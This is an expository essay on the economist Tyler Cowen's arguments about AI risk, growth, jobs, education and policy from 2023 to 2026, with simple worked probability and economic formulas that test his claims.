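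He also said that Alexander had not considered Knightian uncertainty. Frank Knight, the economist from whom Cowen had borrowed the Crusonia plant, distinguished between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. This is a fair objection to an estimate as exact as 33%, but it also applies to Cowen's own claims. If nobody can put odds on the outcome, he cannot know that extinction is a distant possibility or that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, both of which the essay states.

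Alexander responded in a comment, which he noted in *Open Thread 270* and Mowshowitz summarised in his early April newsletter, *AI #6*. Alexander compared AI to climate change, arguing that China's refusal to stop burning coal makes the climate harder to protect but does not make warming less harmful, and that people who worried about warming kept working on it and achieved a good deal.

Cowen's argument about what governments could do is stronger. That same week an open letter had called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and he argued in Bloomberg that the incentives worked against a pause. Mowshowitz objected that Cowen treated cooperation between rivals as hopeless, although rivals who deal with each other repeatedly do sometimes cooperate. He also thought Cowen had misread the letter, which would have let small projects, such as those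 looking for cancer treatments, continue. Schelling had spent much of his career studying how hostile powers can reach limited agreements, so it is surprising that Cowen, his student, dismissed the possibility so quickly. But nobody in the exchange described an agreement that China and the United States would both sign.

In April, Cowen argued on his blog that people who worried about AI had helped inspire the founding of the leading laboratories, and he called them in effect "the greatest accelerationists". He expected their warnings to put national security officials in charge of AI, and doubted that the people who gave the warnings would like the result.

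### The request for a model

In April 2023 Cowen asked GPT-4 to name the leading refereed paper in a major science journal that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI is high. GPT-4 offered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which fitted the description. Cowen concluded in *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023) that no such paper existed. He had also asked people who ought to know, and one answered "zero". If the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, he wrote, someone should be able to model how it would happen, and people who believed the world was at stake should be obsessed with doing so. He added that the lack of a paper did not prove them wrong.

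Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that alignment researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk and had his own under review. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He thought it was enough to show that the danger was a credible scientific hypothesis, which would justify more research whether people put the chance at 10% or 90%.

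A simple model shows why he might think so. Let A be the event that someone builds a very powerful AI system, B that its goals conflict with human interests, C that it does enormous damage, and D that nobody can repair the damage. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is

P = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

With values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 8%. With 0.8 for every step, it is about 41%. The model is useful for showing where two people disagree, but nobody has the data to settle the values. Cowen compared AI with Covid-19 and climate change, where researchers can test their models against past infections and temperatures. There is no record of past encounters with superhuman AI to test a model against.

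His request is also hard to reconcile with his essay. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, nobody can build a reliable model of them, so the lack of a model tells us little about the danger. But the request is a reasonable challenge to people who claim to know that doom is very likely, because anyone that confident should be able to state their assumptions clearly enough for others to attack.

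Cowen repeated the request in May on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also argued that people worried about AI risk were too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk. He later challenged them to bet on their beliefs in financial markets.

### Using the models

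During this argument, Cowen was using language models every day. When The Free Press reprinted his March essay in May 2023 as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the editor noted in the introduction that Cowen used ChatGPT more than Google.

That spring he interviewed GPT-4 on *Conversations with Tyler*, with the model playing Jonathan Swift, the Irish satirist who wrote *Gulliver's Travels*. Mowshowitz found the result impressive by the standards of a year earlier, but thought the answers kept returning to the best-known facts about Swift and offered nothing surprising. He thought Cowen had wanted a different conversation.

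In 2023, Cowen and Tabarrok wrote *How to Learn and Teach Economics with Large Language Models, Including GPT*, a guide to using the models to answer economics questions, work through economic models, write exams and generate research ideas. Much of their advice was about asking better questions by including plenty of detail, asking for comparisons, and requesting an answer in the voice of a particular expert. Cowen followed the last of these suggestions when he searched for a paper on AGI risk, telling GPT-4 to answer as a leading scientist would. Cowen and Tabarrok also warned that the models sometimes invent references.

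In November 2023 he released *GOAT: Who Is the Greatest Economist of All Time and Why Does It Matter?* free online. The main candidates are Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus, John Stuart Mill, John Maynard Keynes, Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. He called it a "generative book" because he published it with an AI assistant that had access to the text. Readers could ask the assistant to summarise a chapter, question Cowen's judgement of an economist or have it test them on what they had read.

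In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he had enjoyed talking with Cowen in 2021 but that Cowen's discussions of AI had become "entirely one-sided" since ChatGPT appeared. He described a book that Cowen "wrote" with AI, apparently *GOAT*, as a novelty that had attracted plenty of attention. The quotation marks around "wrote" are unfair, since Cowen wrote *GOAT* himself and used AI to answer readers' questions about it.

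## AI at the centre of his work, 2025 and 2026

### The case for a slow take-off

In 2023 Cowen argued mostly with people who feared AI. By early 2025 he was also arguing with people who expected it to multiply economic growth within a few years. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) gives his reasons for expecting take-off, the period in which advanced AI changes the economy and society, to be gradual. He wrote that he was about as optimistic about the technology itself as the average person he heard from, and that none of his reasons came from pessimism about the models.

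He began with Baumol's cost disease, an idea he had rejected in 1996. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on schooling, and always want the same quantity of one relative to the other. If the price of factory goods halves, schooling takes up two-thirds of spending. In the same way, the more AI improves some kinds of work, the larger the rest becomes as a share of the economy. Cowen thought that government and the sectors it subsidises would adopt AI slowly and use it badly, and he told one believer in fast change to sit in on a Faculty Senate meeting.

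He also pointed to human bottlenecks. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve, making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole process from 10 years to 8.2. Other bottlenecks include energy and workers who hate AI.

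The "O-ring" model is a more extreme version of this argument. In some kinds of work, the worst performer determines how well the whole group does, as when opponents keep scoring against a basketball team's weakest defender. Cowen expected humans to become the worst performers, so much of a better model's extra intelligence would be wasted whenever it had to work with people.

His other main argument came from history. Electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread. He expected AI to spread faster, but noted that new technologies usually take longer than even sophisticated observers expect. He added that North American growth had seldom been far from 2% a year since 1600, for reasons he could not fully explain. He has since weakened this point by saying that US growth in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was often below 1%, though the statistics are poor.

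The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that a farmer in 2000 BC could have used the same argument about bottlenecks to dismiss the growth that followed the Industrial Revolution. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. The farmer would have been right about that, but growth did eventually speed up enormously, so a long run of steady growth doesn't rule out another acceleration.

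### Half a percentage point

Cowen forecasts that AI will raise annual US growth by half a percentage point, from about 2% to 2.5%. He called this "very much a guess" in 2025. He gave some basis for it in *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana. He said that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998. AI is much better than that software, but he thinks the limit is how quickly people adopt it.

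He estimates that 40% to 50% of the economy, including government, non-profits, higher education and the worst parts of health care, is very inefficient and will adjust slowly. If half the economy gains nothing from AI, the other half must grow one percentage point faster to raise overall growth by half a point. If cost disease increases the slow part to 60%, the rest must grow 1.25 points faster. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% makes output about 10% higher after 20 years and about 16% higher after 30.

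These figures seem modest for someone who expects people to look back in 30 years and feel they have lived in two different worlds. Cowen argues that growth statistics miss much of what matters. A cure for pancreatic cancer has no earlier price to compare with, so statisticians cannot easily turn it into a growth rate. Workers also keep some of the gains as leisure, for example when someone uses AI to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours and doesn't tell the boss.

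Cowen thinks the extra half point would be enough to steady the public debt. He told a New York conference in May 2026 that with 2.5% growth the $39 trillion US debt "converges to a manageable level" (Lichtenberg, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Fortune, 2026). The description of the talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) calls AI the "plan A" for the debt.

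The usual way to check such a claim is to look at the ratio of debt to annual output, b. Each year it changes by roughly

(r − g)b + p

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate, and p is government borrowing before interest payments, as a share of output. Suppose r is 2% and p is 1%. With growth of 2%, the ratio rises by a percentage point every year without limit. With growth of 2.5%, it levels off at 200%. But if the government borrows 3% of output instead of 1%, it levels off only at 600%. Faster growth also tends to push up interest rates, which would cancel some of the benefit. Half a point of growth can therefore stop the ratio from rising forever, as Cowen says, but it does so at a manageable level only if the government also limits its borrowing.

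### Why he called o3 AGI

OpenAI released its model o3 on 16 April 2025. In the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), Cowen wrote that he thought o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it.

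Marcus called the argument "half-assed" and accused Cowen of ignoring well-known sceptics. He also recalled that Cowen had once posted a Francis Bacon quotation invented by ChatGPT, then deleted it without saying so. In a follow-up note, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen conceded that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it. He did not mind if others refused to call it AGI, but insisted that on a vast range of topics "it wipes the floor with the humans". That claim is more useful than calling o3 AGI, because AGI has no agreed test and Cowen had not offered one.

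He called o3 AGI but still expected slow growth, because he thinks AGI is "not much of a social event". He expected people to take a long time to learn to use it, and he did not expect share prices to move much. He told The Economist, in a remark he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), that as AI gets better, weaknesses elsewhere, such as a shortage of energy or data, hold it back more.

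### The forecast and the evidence of 2026

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this combination. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Businesses changed more slowly. A quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

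This supports Cowen's view that adoption lags behind the models, but it does not confirm his half point. A survey that counts businesses gives little idea of how much work they hand to AI. Todd also found that forecasters had underestimated AI companies' revenue, which suggests some customers were adopting AI faster than expected.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, developed a similar idea in his 2026 paper on "weak links", the tasks that hold back the gains from automating others. A simple formula shows how much they can explain. Suppose AI makes a share s of the economy A times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged. If the two parts are fairly poor substitutes for each other, total output is multiplied by

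1 / [(1 − s) + s/A]

With s at one half, output can never more than double, however large A becomes, but Cowen's forecast is far below that ceiling. An extra percentage point of annual growth for 20 years makes the faster half about 22% more productive, which raises total output by about 10%. If AI made that half ten times as productive, output would be about 82% higher. Cowen's forecast therefore requires slow adoption in the private businesses that make up much of the faster half, as well as in universities and government offices.

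Hellermark pressed Cowen on call centres, where AI agents may soon need no human help. Cowen agreed that companies would automate most of that work in less than ten years, but said call centres were a small part of the economy. He said coding had already changed, but he did not know how much everyone else would gain from better code. He would raise his forecast immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI, which he thought highly unlikely.

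### Jobs and status

Cowen expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. He thinks it will generate more ideas in biology and medicine than anyone can test by simulation, so millions of people, most without doctorates, will find work running experiments. New Savanna lists gathering data for AI as the other large category of new jobs. He also expects more jobs in energy and elder care, and more for lawyers, because people will want humans to write the laws that govern AI.

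In July 2026 he argued about automation with Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu had written that automation breaks the link between mass production and shared prosperity, but Cowen said that automation had created that link. Acemoglu replied that automation reduces labour's share of income by moving tasks from workers to machines, and that wages grew after the Second World War largely because new kinds of work appeared alongside automation. He also said that industrial robots had lowered the wages of the workers they competed with. Cowen answered that labour's share, adjusted for pay in company stock, had fallen only from 62% to 60%.

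Both men expect AI to create new tasks, but Acemoglu thinks this depends on choices by companies and governments. Cowen's own argument about bottlenecks partly supports Acemoglu. If regulators and hospitals are too slow to test new drugs, they will also be slow to hire the people who would run the tests.

Cowen expects the main losers to be well-paid professionals. On a February 2026 episode of EconTalk (Hoover Institution, 2026), he told the economist Russ Roberts that a consulting partner on $1.4 million a year might end up earning $300,000 at an energy company in Houston. This would not be a humanitarian disaster, but he thinks such people would hate it, and they have a lot of political influence. He worries most that changes like this will make politics worse, partly because economists have much better models of markets than of governments.

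At the New York conference he said that losing status hurts people more than gaining it pleases them. He expected the "egghead class" to fall in status, while initiative, charisma and even looks would matter more. Immigrants and workers in poor countries, who never had access to elite credentials, might do well. In *Average Is Over* he had expected highly educated people to be the winners.

### Cheating and the university

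Cowen told the same audience that when students cheat with AI, it is "a signal that the whole system is screwed up", and that they are using it to avoid tasks they will not be doing in a few years anyway. He was harder on such users that December in a Free Press column, *AI is about to expose you* (Cowen, 2026), where he wrote that many people who use AI for their homework or their jobs without even checking the result reveal themselves to be "simply lazy". The two statements are compatible, since a bad assignment can still show which students are lazy, but the second puts more of the blame on the cheaters.

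He thinks universities could control cheating if they wanted to. He suggested to Roberts that universities make students do 2% or 3% of their work in a locked room without AI, and call in anyone whose results there are much worse than usual. He would also spend about a third of course time on teaching students to use AI. This need not displace other subjects, because students reading the *Odyssey* can learn to question a model about it.

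His more radical proposal is to let each student take one course taught by AI. A small college might have nobody to teach Tudor England, for example. The AI could set the reading and grade the quizzes, and a human coach, who need not know the subject, could help. Eventually he would have students talk to one AI for a few months and let another grade the conversation. Roberts, the president of Shalem College in Jerusalem, objected that much of education comes from struggling with a text alongside other people, and mentioned his students who had returned from war and were reading the *Iliad* together. Cowen accepted that some courses might need groups, but wanted students to try the alternative and decide for themselves.

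In his course on the history of economic thought, Cowen requires students to use AI for some of their papers and grades what the student and the AI produce together. He once asked students to learn David Ricardo's model from AI before he lectured on it, and then to privately compare its teaching with his.

### Less writing, more talking

Cowen moved from Bloomberg to The Free Press, an online publication founded by the journalist Bari Weiss, in April 2025. In a Marginal Revolution post titled *The Free Press*, he said he liked the energy of a start-up that might fail. He also predicted that AI would soon write better columns than most of those in leading newspapers, but that readers would still want to know what a particular person thought. He therefore wanted to work somewhere that depended on its writers' personalities. He was still writing for The Free Press in December 2026, although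 Lichtenberg had called him a Bloomberg columnist that May.

He dates his change of plans to his early access to GPT-4. He told Sana that within minutes he had concluded "Okay, it's here", and that same day he began thinking about what to do with his career. He has since moved about two-thirds of his effort from writing to podcasts, talks and mentoring. He makes two or three times as many podcasts as before, because people do not want to hear an AI host but often cannot tell whether AI wrote a text. Roberts, recalling a talk Cowen gave at the University of Austin, said Cowen does not use AI to write his columns.

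He also counts AI systems among his readers, and has said that he wrote *GOAT* mostly for them. One benefit is that the models can tailor recommendations to his tastes, using decades of his books, posts and interviews. When he asked for a concert to attend in New York, the first suggestion was the David Murray Quartet at the Village Vanguard, which he agreed was the right choice.

### The book on marginalism

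In March 2026 he published another generative book, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. It is about marginalism, the school of economics his blog is named after, and the last chapter covers why marginalism will dwindle and what will replace it. In *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, Kling quotes a passage on finance where Cowen says that people with degrees in mathematics, computer science and physics are outcompeting economists, because they can learn the economics they need fairly quickly, while few economists can match their quantitative skills.

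New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) accuses Cowen of waiting for the machines to take over. The reviewer, who read the opening pages and the last chapter, says Cowen laments that the intuitions economists took from marginalism no longer seem to work.

Finance is a favourable example for Cowen because a trader who predicts prices correctly makes money without having to explain them. A government that wants to know what a new tax would do also needs an explanation. Cowen predicts that marginalist reasoning will decline, but his own writing on AI shows that it is still useful. He used it when he told Patel that the marginal value of more intelligence falls as other constraints tighten.

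### The arms race and calls to slow down

His main statement on AI policy in 2026 was the Free Press column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", published on 15 March. Its subtitle is a warning that the government may be tempted to put the brakes on AI but America's enemies will not. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued against nationalising AI because private companies had built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software.

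Cowen was also wary of American power. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which might become "the bad guy itself". He gave the Vietnam War as an example of what the United States can do and thought the country might behave worse with fewer constraints. He therefore wanted to combine fast technological progress and careful military procurement with some of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s and 1970s. In his 2023 essay, by contrast, he had treated longer American leadership simply as a reason to go ahead.

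He still sees advantages in that leadership. He told the former US officials Sullivan and Finer (2026) in *AI With a Western Soul* that the smartest models are very Western in outlook, and that their worldwide use is arguably the biggest soft-power victory in history.

On 28 April 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named Cowen to its Economic Advisory Council (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*). The council's ten economists advise the company on AI's effects on jobs and growth (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). The appointment is relevant to Cowen's case against nationalisation because Anthropic is one of the companies a government might take over.

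In a column for The Free Press in the summer of 2026, Cowen answered "Not much" to a friend who had asked what could stop or significantly slow AI. He accepted that there might be a bubble and that large AI companies might go bankrupt. Situational Awareness, the hedge fund run by his former grant recipient Leopold Aschenbrenner, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. But Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and he thought the foundations of AI would survive a crash too.

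In September, after that column, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the risks of AI, and Day (2026) reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that leading figures in the industry wanted to slow down. Later that month, in the Marginal Revolution post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, had already begun. Tabarrok wrote that post, so it is not evidence of what Cowen thinks.

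Cowen also worries about how gloomy writing about AI affects the models, which learn from what people write. He compared the writers to parents who keep saying in front of their child that he may grow up to be Hitler. Most such children would turn out fine, he said, but the parents would be raising the risk.

### The market challenge

Since 2023 Cowen has asked people who expect an AI disaster which investments would pay off if they are right. In his 2025 post he argued that traders know about AI and that market prices do not reflect any very rapid transformation. He added that if those who fear AI know better than the traders, they should be able to make money.

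Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI had mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommended options that pay out if the whole stock market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and may also kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. The opposite bet is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view was so hard to tell apart from optimism, but he blamed optimists too, for calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer".

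His reply is right about extinction. Suppose an investor thinks Nvidia shares will double if humanity survives, while cash will keep its value. Both are worthless to her if everyone dies, so she should prefer the shares whether she puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 50%. Her choice shows what she expects AI to do to Nvidia's profits, but not how dangerous she thinks AI is.

Cowen's challenge works better against people who expect a very fast transformation. If investors expected to be much richer or dead soon, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. Someone who foresees this before other investors do could bet against long-term government bonds. The bet pays off only if the others come to agree while there is still time to collect, so a person could reasonably fear AI and still decline the bet.
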